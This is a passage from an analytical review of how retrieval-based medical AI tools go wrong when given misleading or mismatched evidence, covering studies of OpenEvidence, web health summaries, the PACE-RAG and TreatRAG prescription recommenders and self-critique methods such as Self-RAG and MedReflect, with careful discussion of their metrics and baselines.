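In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from outside medicine that avoiding an answer that belongs to a different question is easier than finding the right one. They tested search agents, models that run several searches before answering, on four sets of general questions. For each question, they wrote a close variant with a different answer and added documents that truthfully answered the variant. In one example, the question asked for the official winner of the Best Picture award, and the added document named the film that the presenters had first announced by mistake.

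Across 12 combinations of model and question set, the added documents lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the XBench question set, where it gave the variant's answer 27.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by only 3.3 points on the same questions. The added documents appeared in the search results in every run the researchers inspected, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in only two. Much of the difference may therefore come from which results each model opened.

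The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question and its constraints fixed, and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The share of answers that matched the variant fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. The share of answers that were missing or wrong in some other way rose from 27.3% to 32.0%. The instruction reduced misattribution more than it improved accuracy.

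Evidence can mislead a model even when the model identifies a mismatch. In one case, the task was to find a compound's identification number in a chemical database, and an added document gave a molecular weight of 325.8. Tongyi distinguished this figure from an identification number, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number. An entity check limited to the final citation could miss this kind of error, because the unsuitable document affected the search rather than the wording of the answer.

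A test of the complete system would count how many flagged answers become correct, how many become refusals and how many become new errors. It should also include drugs for which good evidence exists, to show whether the check makes the model refuse too often.

### The right drug in the wrong setting

Evidence can concern the right drug and still not answer the question. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of how models weigh medical evidence, includes a claim about the cancer drug olaparib as maintenance treatment after a cancer has responded to first-line chemotherapy. One of the added passages instead reports a benefit from olaparib after a relapse. A check that compares only the drug and the disease would miss this difference.

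The dose and schedule can matter just as much. Another case in the same test starts with evidence that vitamin D plus calcium reduced falls, then adds a trial in which a large annual dose of vitamin D led to more falls. An answer that quoted either result as the effect of vitamin D in general could mislead a prescriber.

To detect these mismatches, a check would have to compare the disease stage, dose, patients and comparison treatment as well as the drug. Each added condition would catch more errors but also exclude more evidence, because few trials match a patient in every respect. Doctors have to judge which differences matter, and that judgment is much harder to check automatically than a drug's name.

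### Errors in OpenEvidence

Invented references were once a more obvious problem. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), more than 40% of the citations from the Claude and Gemini models of the time, and 25.5% of ChatGPT's, could not be found on PubMed when reviewers checked. OpenEvidence, the retrieval-based tool for clinicians, invented none. When reviewers marked down a general model's answer for relevance, it was often because a study's patients did not quite fit the question, such as people with ulcerative colitis when the question was about Crohn's disease, a different inflammatory bowel disease.

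Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not assess whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims, so an answer about one drug that cited a trial of another could have passed.

Smith (2026), in *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found mistakes in the tool's dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply, which is a case of real evidence applied to the wrong question. The dosing error may have a different cause, since the excessive dose could have come from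 a faulty source, an entry about another drug or the model itself.

The study combined a review of published research on OpenEvidence with a set of specific drug-therapy queries, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of health librarians in Wisconsin. Queries chosen this way can show that the tool makes such errors and give pharmacists examples to watch for, but they can't show how often the errors occur in ordinary use or whether OpenEvidence is less reliable than its competitors. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools together with other resources, which is sensible even if the errors are rare, because a single excessive dose can do serious harm.

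The tool has also changed since the researchers tested it. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company introduced three new production models in September and that its Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The new models may have corrected the errors that Bergsbaken's team found, but the MedQA score does not show this, because choosing the right answer in an exam does not require citing a study that fits the question.

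Many clinicians could encounter any remaining errors. Smith cites the company's claim that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use the tool. Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that in December 2026 the company began offering hospitals free system-wide deployment, connected to their electronic health records.

### Accurate extracts that mislead

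Wong and colleagues argue that an accurate answer can still mislead a patient. To test this, they put 178 health queries, written with advice from physicians, to Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, two services that summarise web pages for the public. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers and checked a sample of its labels themselves.

Some queries concerned 13 diagnoses whose existence or validity is disputed. When the query was only the name of the condition, both services always mentioned the dispute. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms, Google's answers mentioned it 56% of the time and Perplexity's 69%. A list of symptoms that matches its source word for word can still lead a patient to think the diagnosis is well established.

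The researchers also asked why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and why it was dangerous. They compared the web pages cited in the two answers, $A$ and $B$, using Jaccard similarity, the share of all the cited pages that appear in both:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average overlap between the pages cited in the two answers was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. At 0.16, two answers that each cited ten pages would share about three. When both answers cited the same page, they drew on very different parts of it. A patient who already fears an operation will therefore tend to receive evidence that supports the fear. Only 4% of Google's answers about complications, and 5% of Perplexity's, gave figures for how rare the complications were.

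Omitting a condition stated in a source can change its meaning. One answer to a question about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer stated that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to prevent the cancer from returning. The cited source described that wish, but it also explained that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. An entity check would pass this answer because the source is about the right operation, and a claim-by-claim check would pass it because patients do give that reason.

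Wong and colleagues want systems to consider why a user is asking, the source's overall argument, and how the user is likely to act on the answer. They discuss the objection that a service should return only what the user requested, since someone who asks about complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people tend to seek health information that confirms their existing beliefs, and that even good health literacy does not fully prevent this.

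The objection is stronger for a clinical tool, because a doctor who asks about a drug's side effects usually knows why patients take it. But it does not justify leaving out a condition that determines which patients should have the treatment, because doctors need that information as much as patients do. The experiment did not measure what patients believed after reading the answers. It also tested the services as they were around the start of 2025, so its percentages may not describe current versions.

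## Copying prescriptions from patient records, and the PACE-RAG check

Even accurate records of past patients can mislead a model into recommending whatever most of the retrieved patients took, a tendency called majority bias. Huh and colleagues designed PACE-RAG to prevent this by using other patients' records to check a draft prescription. In their tests, PACE-RAG did better than ordinary similar-patient retrieval, but on one of the two datasets a program that repeated each patient's last prescription did almost as well as PACE-RAG.

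### How similar patients can mislead a model

*TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), one of the systems that Huh and colleagues compared with their own, finds similar patients by matching words. It writes out each patient's visits as plain text, listing the diagnoses and drugs, and splits the text into short runs of words. It then computes the Jaccard similarity between two patients, which is the share of all their runs that appear in both texts. It keeps a past patient only if the score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which usually leaves fewer than six. The model receives these records with the current patient's history and predicts the next prescription. If no past patient passes the threshold, the model uses the current patient's history alone.

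The patients in the following example are invented. A man of 74 with Parkinson's disease takes levodopa, the standard treatment, and pramipexole, which imitates the brain chemical dopamine. He has started to see people who are not there. Pramipexole can cause hallucinations, so his doctor stops it and adds quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often use in Parkinson's disease. Before the doctor decides, a retrieval system finds five similar patients:

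| Patient | Hallucinations | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Levodopa, pramipexole |
| B | No | Levodopa, pramipexole, amantadine |
| C | No | Levodopa, pramipexole, amantadine |
| D | No | Levodopa, pramipexole, amantadine |
| E | Yes | Levodopa, quetiapine |

All five resemble the man in age, diagnosis and most of the wording of their notes. A model that recommends whatever most of them took will choose levodopa, pramipexole and amantadine. That keeps pramipexole, which is probably causing the hallucinations, and adds amantadine, which can also cause them. Patient E's record is the useful one, but the other four patients took pramipexole. Sun and colleagues found that models tend to choose the answer that appears most often, which suggests that a language model could make this mistake even without being told to count.

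### Scoring a list of drugs

Researchers usually test these systems by hiding a real prescription and comparing it with the recommended list. Precision is then the share of recommended drugs that the doctor prescribed, and recall is the share of prescribed drugs that the system recommended. F1 combines the two as before, and Jaccard similarity now compares two lists of drugs. For a single prescription, Jaccard similarity equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so it ranks recommendations in the same order as F1 but gives lower numbers. Researchers often compute each score per visit and then average across visits. All scores below are out of 100.

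For the man with hallucinations, the doctor's list is levodopa and quetiapine, and three possible recommendations score as follows:

| Recommendation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice: levodopa, pramipexole, amantadine | 33 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Last prescription: levodopa, pramipexole | 50 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Levodopa, pramipexole, quetiapine | 67 | 100 | 80 | 67 |

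Repeating the last prescription scores higher than following the majority, although it ignores the new symptom. The third list has a high F1 of 80 but leaves the man on pramipexole. These scores count every wrong drug equally, so an unnecessary laxative lowers them as much as a dangerous sedative.

The drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate is meant to measure safety. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) explains that a prescription of $m$ drugs contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and the DDI rate is the share of those pairs that interact:

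$$\text{DDI rate}=\frac{\text{number of interacting pairs}}{m(m-1)/2}$$

It recommends reporting the number of drugs and interacting pairs along with the rate, because similar rates can correspond to very different risks. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, so three interactions give a rate of 6.7%. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, so ten interactions give a lower rate of 5.3%, even though the patient faces more than three times as many interactions.

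A low rate also does not mean that the drugs suit the patient. Quetiapine can weaken the effects of levodopa and pramipexole. If an interaction list contained only those two pairs, the doctor's prescription would have a DDI rate of 100%, because its only pair of drugs is on the list, and the majority choice would have a rate of zero. Doctors sometimes combine interacting drugs deliberately. *Leave No Patient Behind* (2024) therefore compares the DDI rate of its recommender for patients with rare diseases with the rate of the real prescriptions, as well as with the rates of other systems.

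### TreatRAG's results and the evidence for majority bias

Records of similar patients can help a weak model a great deal. Liu and colleagues tested TreatRAG on MIMIC-IV, a large research database of de-identified hospital records. TreatRAG raised the F1 score of BioMistral, a biomedical model, from 23 to 54, and that of the smaller BioGPT from 14 to 34.

Part of this gain may come from learning how to name drugs. Without retrieval, 84% of BioGPT's drug terms matched no valid drug class, compared with 40% when it was given other patients' prescriptions. Among patients with a diagnosis found in fewer than 100 patients' records, retrieval did not improve BioMistral's F1, which stayed at 27, but it raised BioGPT's from 14 to 33.

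Huh and colleagues tested TreatRAG and PACE-RAG on two datasets. The first came from 330 people with Parkinson's disease at one Korean-language hospital service, with 64 patients and 767 visits held back for testing. Software translated the notes into English, and the systems predicted the drugs in the doctor's plan from the rest of the note. The second was a MIMIC-IV sample of 391 patients and 1,094 hospital admissions, for which the systems received lists of diagnoses instead of full notes and predicted classes of drug, such as "Heparin group".

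On the Parkinson's data, TreatRAG with Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 86.2% but a precision of 46.8%. It found most of the drugs the doctors prescribed, but on average more than half of the drugs it recommended were ones they had not prescribed. Majority bias would produce this pattern, as would any other tendency to recommend too many drugs. The pattern was reversed among MIMIC-IV patients with a medication history, where TreatRAG's precision was 73.3% and its recall only 29.7%, so its main error there was leaving drugs out.

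Huh and colleagues also measured what share of the different drugs in the top $k$ retrieved records the current patient's doctor had prescribed. For TreatRAG, this share fell from 49.3% with one record to 33.2% with seven. With PACE-RAG's searches, it was 37.2% with seven. The researchers attribute TreatRAG's decline to routine drugs that dominate the retrieved records. The measure shows that extra records bring in more unsuitable drugs, but it counts each drug once regardless of how many patients took it, so it cannot show that the most common ones dominate.

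### PACE-RAG step by step

PACE-RAG calls the same language model several times. In the first call, the model $M$ drafts a prescription, $Y_0=M(x_t,H)$, from the current note $x_t$ and the patient's earlier visits $H$. The prompt instructs it to start from the patient's current drugs and change them only for a definite reason. For the man with hallucinations, suppose the draft lists levodopa, quetiapine and donepezil (a dementia drug) and drops pramipexole, as his doctor did.

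Next, the model picks up to two phrases, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that describe new, worsening or unresolved problems. It must copy them exactly from the note and avoid broad terms such as "Parkinson's disease", which would match nearly every patient in the collection. Here it might choose "seeing people who are not there". If the patient is stable, it should return no phrases, and the system then retrieves no cases.

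The system searches for each phrase separately. From the database $D$ it keeps up to seven records whose similarity to the phrase is at least 0.9:

$$D_i=\operatorname{top}_7\{d\in D:\cos(f_i,d)\ge 0.9\}$$

For the man, this search should find patients like E, whose notes describe hallucinations, rather than patients A to D. The hospital data has no notes, so the phrases there are diagnoses such as "Acute kidney failure".

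The model then reads the retrieved cases and lists the drugs that doctors added for that problem. This list, $T_i$, is the prescribing tendency. The instructions exclude drugs that those patients were already taking and require an empty list if the cases do not clearly show an addition. In the example, $T_1$ contains only quetiapine.

The refinement stage compares the draft with these tendencies. If $A$ is the list of drugs the patient currently takes and $\hat Y$ is the final prescription, its rules amount to

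$$\hat Y=A\cup\Bigl(Y_0\cap\bigcup_i T_i\Bigr)$$

The model keeps every current drug and adds a new drug from the draft only if that drug also appears in a tendency list. The man therefore stays on levodopa and pramipexole and also gets quetiapine, which the similar cases support. The model removes donepezil from the draft because it isn't in a tendency list. If the final list would otherwise be empty, the model can take a drug from the tendency lists.

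In a final call, the model writes a summary for the doctor that covers the patient's condition, the evidence from similar cases and a reason for each drug. This step comes after the decision, so it explains the prescription but does not check it.

The formula protects against majority bias. Amantadine cannot enter the man's prescription merely because three similar patients took it, since the draft must also propose it. The same rule normally prevents retrieved cases from correcting an omission in the draft, even when every similar patient received the missing drug.

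The rules have a more serious weakness with drugs that the patient should stop. The draft had correctly dropped pramipexole, but the refinement stage put it back. "Remove" applies only to the draft's new suggestions. For a stable patient with no retrieved cases, the rules remove every new suggestion, so the output is $A$, an exact copy of the current prescription.

### Scores, specialists and speed

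With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, PACE-RAG reached an F1 of 80.84 on the Parkinson's data and 47.22 on MIMIC-IV. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 76.30 and 36.93. For each model, these were the highest F1 scores of any method Huh and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-72B, nine times the size of Qwen3-8B, scored 72.84 and 39.17.

In a separate experiment on the Parkinson's data, Huh and colleagues compared ways of checking the draft. The draft alone scored 76.7. Adding MedReflect, a method in which the model checks its own answer, lowered the score to 72.7, while adding PACE-RAG's tendency and refinement stages raised it to 81.0. They conclude that these two stages are essential for verifying the retrieved data. Using clinical guidelines instead of similar cases gave a score of 69.4, and using both gave 80.1.

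Parkinson's specialists compared 30 pairs of answers from PACE-RAG and a system that retrieves guidelines, without knowing which system wrote each answer. PACE-RAG won or tied in 70% of the overall judgments and lost the other 30%. It won or tied in more than 70% of judgments on the other five criteria, which included safety and clinical reasoning. Counting ties with wins makes the result look stronger than it is. The specialists did not compare PACE-RAG with TreatRAG or with a copy of the last prescription.

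In one published pair, both systems prescribed amantadine, which the patient already took, so the specialists could only judge the explanations. PACE-RAG's explanation described the patient as stable and recommended amantadine for dyskinesia (involuntary movements), but also included a warning that long-term use may lead to dyskinesia. The patient had actually complained of numbness in the leg, which neither system treated as a reason to change anything.

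PACE-RAG's extra calls made responses take 3.61 times as long. *Tabular Population Priors as Structured Retrieval for EHR Medication Set Prediction* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 10.2 seconds per admission in a later test with GPT-4o-mini. A doctor could probably tolerate that wait for a difficult prescription, but it may be too long for a check that runs on every order.

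### Repeating the last prescription

Most people with a chronic disease leave a routine visit with the same drugs they came in with. Huh and colleagues therefore included a baseline called Copy-History, which repeats the patient's last prescription without using a language model. It scored an F1 of 80.06 on the Parkinson's data, only 0.78 points below PACE-RAG's best result. Its accuracy was higher than PACE-RAG's, at 84.82 compared with 82.75.

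The F1 difference is too small to show that PACE-RAG is better on this dataset. Repeated runs of PACE-RAG varied by about 0.12 points, but that reflects only randomness in the model's output. The larger uncertainty comes from the test set, which has just 64 patients, many of whom contributed a series of similar visits.

The copying baseline also changes how to interpret the experiment on checking the draft. The draft scored 76.7, and the tendency and refinement stages added 4.4 points. Simply repeating the last prescription would have added 3.4. Most of the improvement on the Parkinson's data could therefore come from restoring drugs that the draft had wrongly dropped, without any useful evidence from other patients.

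On MIMIC-IV, PACE-RAG with Qwen3-8B beat copying by 6.65 points, which is harder to dismiss. The Llama version fell below copying on both datasets. The appendices report several intermediate systems that help to separate the effects:

| System | Parkinson's F1 | MIMIC-IV F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last prescription | 80.06 | 40.57 |
| Copy, then let the model adjust it | 78.00 | 34.62 |
| Copy, then add drugs from generally similar patients | 77.41 | 39.86 |
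| Copy, then add drugs from cases with the same problem | 79.90 | 42.87 |
| PACE-RAG without tendency analysis | 79.17 | 40.86 |
| PACE-RAG without problem-specific retrieval | 79.56 | 44.88 |
| PACE-RAG without the rule to keep current drugs | 80.73 | 47.46 |
| PACE-RAG, Qwen3-8B | 80.84 | 47.22 |
| PACE-RAG, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.30 | 36.93 |

Letting the model edit the copied list made the list worse on both datasets, as did adding drugs from generally similar patients. On the Parkinson's data, the only partial system that beat simple copying was the one without the keep rule.

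The MIMIC-IV results support the check better. Without tendency analysis, PACE-RAG's score fell to 40.86, almost the same as copying, so that step accounts for nearly all of the gain. The full system also scored 4.35 points higher than the version that copied the last prescription and added drugs from cases with the same problem. PACE-RAG adds a drug only when the draft and the retrieved cases agree, which may have kept out many wrong additions. The two systems may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this requirement.

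Removing the rule to keep current drugs made almost no difference. Huh and colleagues take this as evidence that PACE-RAG does not succeed merely because it is instructed to repeat the patient's history. However, the prompt for the first draft also includes an instruction to start from the current drugs and keep them unless there is a reason to change, so the model could still copy the list without the later rule.

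### Does the check avoid majority patterns?

The tendency step is less selective for MIMIC-IV than for Parkinson's disease, because the MIMIC-IV instructions are to include routine hospital drugs, such as heparin and laxatives, when these accompany a diagnosis across many similar cases. This is sensible for predicting hospital prescriptions, since most inpatients need some routine care. But it means that the step meant to prevent majority bias was deliberately collecting majority patterns on MIMIC-IV, the dataset where PACE-RAG clearly beat copying.

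Huh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the drugs in the tendency lists were relevant, and it approved 96.4% on the Parkinson's data and 83.5% on MIMIC-IV. They instructed it to count routine supportive care as relevant and to answer "true" when uncertain. These rates can show that few of the additions were nonsensical, but not that the step excluded common background drugs.

On MIMIC-IV, replacing the retrieved cases with other patients lowered PACE-RAG's score surprisingly little, from 47.22 with the normal search to 46.74 with patients of low similarity and 44.79 with randomly chosen patients. Replacing the specific problem with a generic diagnosis lowered it more, to 40.02. Knowing which problem to treat was apparently more useful than finding the most similar patients. If almost any set of inpatients gives nearly the same score, much of what the model takes from them is probably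 general hospital practice.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea more directly. They kept PACE-RAG's other steps but replaced its patient search with a table of how often doctors prescribed each drug class $a$ to patients with each diagnosis $d$. To avoid simply favouring drugs that everyone receives, they used a ratio called lift:

$$\text{lift}(d,a)=\frac{\hat p(a\mid d)}{\hat p(a)}$$

Suppose 60% of all inpatients and 66% of those with pneumonia receive a laxative, giving it a lift of 1.1. If 5% of all inpatients and 40% of those with pneumonia receive a certain antibiotic, its lift is 8. The antibiotic therefore ranks far higher, even though fewer pneumonia patients take it. For a patient with several diagnoses, the method averages a drug's prescribing rates across those diagnoses, then divides by its overall rate.

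On 1,004 MIMIC-IV admissions, the table raised PACE-RAG's F1 from 30.3 to 33.8, with gains for patients with few diagnoses and for those with many. The table's top-ranked drugs scored 24.8 without a language model, so the model did more than copy them. GPT-4o-mini scored 22.3 when given only the diagnoses.

Majority bias is therefore too simple a description of the problem. Patterns from a large population can be better evidence than a few individual records, provided the method adjusts for drugs that are common everywhere. With only seven cases, a majority is four people, and an unusual hospital ward or a loose match can easily produce one. Neither approach alone would show that the man with hallucinations needs to stop pramipexole.

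### Patients with no earlier prescription

A system that depends on copying should fail when it has nothing to copy. Huh and colleagues divided their results by whether the patient had a recent medication history, and the difference was large:

| Data and patient group | TreatRAG F1 | PACE-RAG F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, with history | 60.1 | 84.0 |
| Parkinson's, without history | 35.6 | 2.7 |
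| MIMIC-IV, with history | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, without history | 24.7 | 4.8 |

Chung, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *ARMED* when they ran the public PACE-RAG code with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions. PACE-RAG scored 52.7 for patients with earlier admissions and 7.2 for those without. Its overall score was 35.6, compared with 40.1 for their own version of TreatRAG.

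The rules probably explain this. When a patient has no current drugs, $A$ is empty, so the prescription can contain only drugs that appear in both the draft and the tendency lists. The draft prompt also asks for a conservative, minimal prescription when the patient has no medication list. TreatRAG lets the model take drugs directly from similar patients, which is risky, but for a new patient, what most similar patients received may be the best available starting point.

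Chung and colleagues' own system, ARMED, scored 54.6 on patients with earlier admissions and 45.1 on those without, so a retrieval method does not have to fail on new patients. ARMED first searches with the patient's full list of diagnoses. If the matches are weak, a small model splits the list into narrower searches. Their results also complicate the case for problem-specific retrieval, because removing irrelevant cases can also remove the evidence for the patient's other conditions. When they always used narrow searches, a larger share of the retrieved drugs matched the real prescription (26.9% compared with 24.1%), but the records covered fewer of the drugs the patient needed (63.3% compared with 71.7%), and F1 fell from 41.8 to 39.4.

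PACE-RAG's overall scores in both reruns were much lower than the 47.22 in Huh and colleagues' best MIMIC-IV result. This suggests that the original result may not hold for another sample of patients, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong, because Agarwal and colleagues used a different model and both teams prepared the hospital data differently from the original study. Both teams were also presenting alternatives to PACE-RAG's retrieval method, though each used the same model for every system it compared.

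Drug recommenders other than language models can also depend on patient history. *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation* (2022) presents COGNet, an earlier system that compares the patient's present condition with past visits and copies the drugs that still seem suitable. *Leave No Patient Behind* reports that COGNet's performance declines significantly when it treats every visit as a new patient's. Checking whether the condition has changed before copying a drug is a better idea than keeping every drug, but this method still needs a past prescription.

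### Stopping and starting drugs

A doctor needs most help when a prescription should change. Huh and colleagues examined these decisions separately, and the table gives the percentage of each kind that the systems predicted correctly:

| Doctor's decision | TreatRAG, Parkinson's | PACE-RAG, Parkinson's | TreatRAG, MIMIC-IV | PACE-RAG, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a drug | 98.61 | 99.85 | 43.08 | 93.40 |
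| Stop a drug | 3.47 | 1.39 | 61.38 | 7.78 |
| Start a drug | 15.84 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.54 |

As expected from its rules, PACE-RAG almost never stopped a drug when the doctor did. On the Parkinson's data, the model without retrieval correctly stopped 18.75% of these drugs. PACE-RAG also predicted less than 1% of the drugs that doctors started for Parkinson's patients, and less than 2% on MIMIC-IV. That is hard to reconcile with its clear advantage over copying on MIMIC-IV. These figures for stopped and started drugs may come from the weaker Llama version.

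Huh and colleagues emphasise a combined score for keeping and stopping drugs, on which PACE-RAG did best, with 89.99% on the Parkinson's data and 63.67% on MIMIC-IV. Let $p$ be the share of current drugs that doctors continued. The combined score is then

$$\text{decision accuracy}=p\times\text{continue accuracy}+(1-p)\times\text{stop accuracy}$$

Solving this with PACE-RAG's figures gives a $p$ of about 90.0% for the Parkinson's data and 65.3% for MIMIC-IV. A program that kept every drug would get all the continuations right and all the stops wrong, so it would score $p$. That score would match PACE-RAG's on the Parkinson's data and beat it on MIMIC-IV.

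GPT-4o also checked whether the patient's record and the retrieved cases supported each medication change. It classified 32.4% of TreatRAG's changes as unsupported removals, compared with 5.1% of PACE-RAG's. The rates of unsupported additions were nearly equal, at 4.3% and 4.4%. Fewer unjustified removals would benefit patients, since suddenly losing a necessary drug can be harmful. But PACE-RAG also missed most of the justified removals, so its lower rate may reflect a tendency to remove few drugs at all.

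### What doctors prescribed as the standard

F1 measures agreement with a past doctor's prescriptions, which may have been wrong. If the doctor forgot to stop pramipexole after the man's hallucinations began, a system that kept the drug would score higher than one that correctly stopped it. Copying can also carry forward an outdated medication list. None of these tests measured whether the recommended drugs helped patients.

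The prescriptions also lack details that determine whether a drug is safe. Chung and colleagues note that their drug classes do not include dose or route of administration, and they did not check for interactions or ask clinicians to assess the recommendations. Liu and colleagues left interaction checking for future work. PACE-RAG's refinement rules do not look up interactions either, so the system can approve a dangerous combination if the patient already takes one of the drugs and similar patients received the other.

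A test can avoid rewarding repetition by excluding drugs that recur across a patient's visits. *Contrastive Learning on Medical Intents for Sequential Prescription Recommendation* (2024) does this because recommending the same treatment again is fairly easy. Testing PACE-RAG this way would remove most of the advantage of copying and show whether retrieved cases help the model choose new drugs. It would still not measure the decision to stop pramipexole, which requires a separate score for drugs that the patient should no longer take.

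## Asking a model to criticise its own answer

PACE-RAG compares a draft prescription with other patients' records. A cheaper check, self-critique, adds no new evidence. The model drafts an answer, then the same model judges the draft and may change it. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the retrieved context and $M$ the model, the steps are

$$y_0=M(x,c),\qquad k=M(x,c,y_0),\qquad y_1=M(x,c,y_0,k)$$

where $y_0$ is the draft, $k$ the criticism and $y_1$ the final answer. Every input is either part of the original prompt or something the model generated from it. Self-critique can therefore correct a mistake in how the model used its information. If the retrieved text is wrong, the model has only its parametric knowledge to set against it.

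### Choosing the best-supported sentence

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to judge its answer as it writes. Among its ordinary words, the model generates labels called reflection tokens. One label triggers a search. For each retrieved passage $d$, the model labels the passage's relevance, drafts the next sentence $y_t$ from it, and labels how fully the passage supports that sentence and how useful the response is. The system then scores each candidate sentence:

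$$f(y_t,d)=p(y_t\mid x,d,y_{<t})+w_{\text{rel}}s_{\text{rel}}+w_{\text{sup}}s_{\text{sup}}+w_{\text{use}}s_{\text{use}}$$

Each $s$ is the probability the model assigns to the best label of its kind, such as "fully supported". The default weights $w$ are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The system improves the answer by keeping the highest-scoring candidates, without rewriting any sentences.

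The 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG scored 72.4% on PubHealth, a public-health fact-checking test. The same base model scored 64.3% after training on the same examples without reflection tokens or passages. ChatGPT scored 70.1% without retrieval and 54.7% with it, so Self-RAG seems to have handled retrieved passages much better than ChatGPT did.

The support label, however, measures faithfulness to the retrieved text. In the invented example of the woman with knee pain, the misprinted entry fully supports the sentence "up to 8 grams a day", so that sentence can score as well as a correct one from a correct entry. Asai and colleagues found that giving the support label more weight made citations more precise on general-knowledge questions. If the source contained a misprint, the extra weight would also make the model more likely to choose the misprinted dose.

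Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found Self-RAG's labelling model unsuitable for biomedical text and trained a new one on 5,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. On three sets of medical questions, their system, Self-BioRAG, scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the best open model of up to 7 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came from training on medical instructions, so the 7.2 points do not measure the value of self-critique.

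The evidence is weaker still for prescribing. Huh and colleagues found that Self-RAG scored an F1 of 48.7 on the Parkinson's data, compared with 80.1 for copying the last prescription. On MIMIC-IV, Self-RAG scored 43.0 and copying scored 40.6.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model with good information about a subject tends to give the same facts each time, while invented details vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this pattern to find false statements. Their method generates $N$ more answers to the same question, with some randomness, and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each new answer supports the sentence:

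$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

Here $x_i^n$ is 0 if answer $n$ supports sentence $i$, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the verdict is unclear. A high score means the sentence is probably made up. The method does not change the answer, so a developer still has to decide what to do with flagged sentences.

Manakul and colleagues tested the sampling idea on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, comparing each with 20 extra answers from the model. They did not test medical text. The scores for whole biographies had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of accuracy. Comparing the biographies with real Wikipedia paragraphs instead of the extra answers raised the correlation to 0.86. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the sampling idea to single facts, because one sentence can contain both true and false ones.

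Repeated answers are weak evidence of correctness when they all come from the same misleading prompt. Suppose the prompt includes the misprinted paracetamol entry and 19 of 20 new answers repeat 8 grams. The disagreement score is only 0.05, so the wrong dose looks reliable. If the system generated the new answers without the entry and 18 of them gave 4 grams, the score would be 0.9 and the check would flag the dose. This version resembles the comparison in ClashEval and has the same drawback, because it would also flag a correct dose if the recommendation had changed after the model was trained.

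### Revising a draft

In *MedReflect*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a first answer, a question about its weak point, a reply to that question and a corrected answer, all in one response. They built the training examples from mistakes. In one, the model was asked how to investigate painless blood in the urine of a 60-year-old smoker and chose an ultrasound scan, but the answer key gave a microscope test for cancer cells. The researchers located the sentence that led to the mistake, told the model it was wrong, and had it write a question and reply that would lead to the right answer. They also masked medical terms in doctors' replies to patients, had the model fill them in, and used the terms it often got wrong. They kept a question and reply only if the pair led to the known answer in more than 80% of repeated trials.

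Training on 2,000 of these examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MedQA exam questions from 57.0% to 75.5%, and on PubMedQA from 55.6% to 75.3%. The same examples without the reflections gave only 57.3% on MedQA. Keeping only the reflective questions gave 63.7%, and keeping only the replies gave 61.8%, so most of the gain on MedQA depended on having both. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 58.7% to 64.9% on MedQA and from 75.2% to 75.3% on PubMedQA.

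A model in use has no answer key to identify its mistakes. Each reflection example used in training also starts with an error, which may encourage the model to revise answers that were already right. This might be why MedReflect lowered the score of the draft prescriptions in Huh and colleagues' tests, although they did not establish the cause.

*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) used prompts instead of training. One model plays every member of a panel. It names the relevant specialties, then writes an analysis in the role of each specialist, with about five analysing the question and two the answer options. It summarises these analyses in a report, and each specialist votes on it. Any specialist who votes against the report proposes a change, and the model revises the report until the vote is unanimous or five rounds have passed. A final call to the model chooses an answer based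 on the report.

With GPT-4, the panel averaged 86.7% on nine sets of medical questions, compared with 80.6% for a direct answer. Taking the most common of five step-by-step answers, a simpler use of extra computing, scored 83.0%. The panel's advantage over this simpler method was 3.7 points with GPT-4 and 1.2 points with GPT-3.5.

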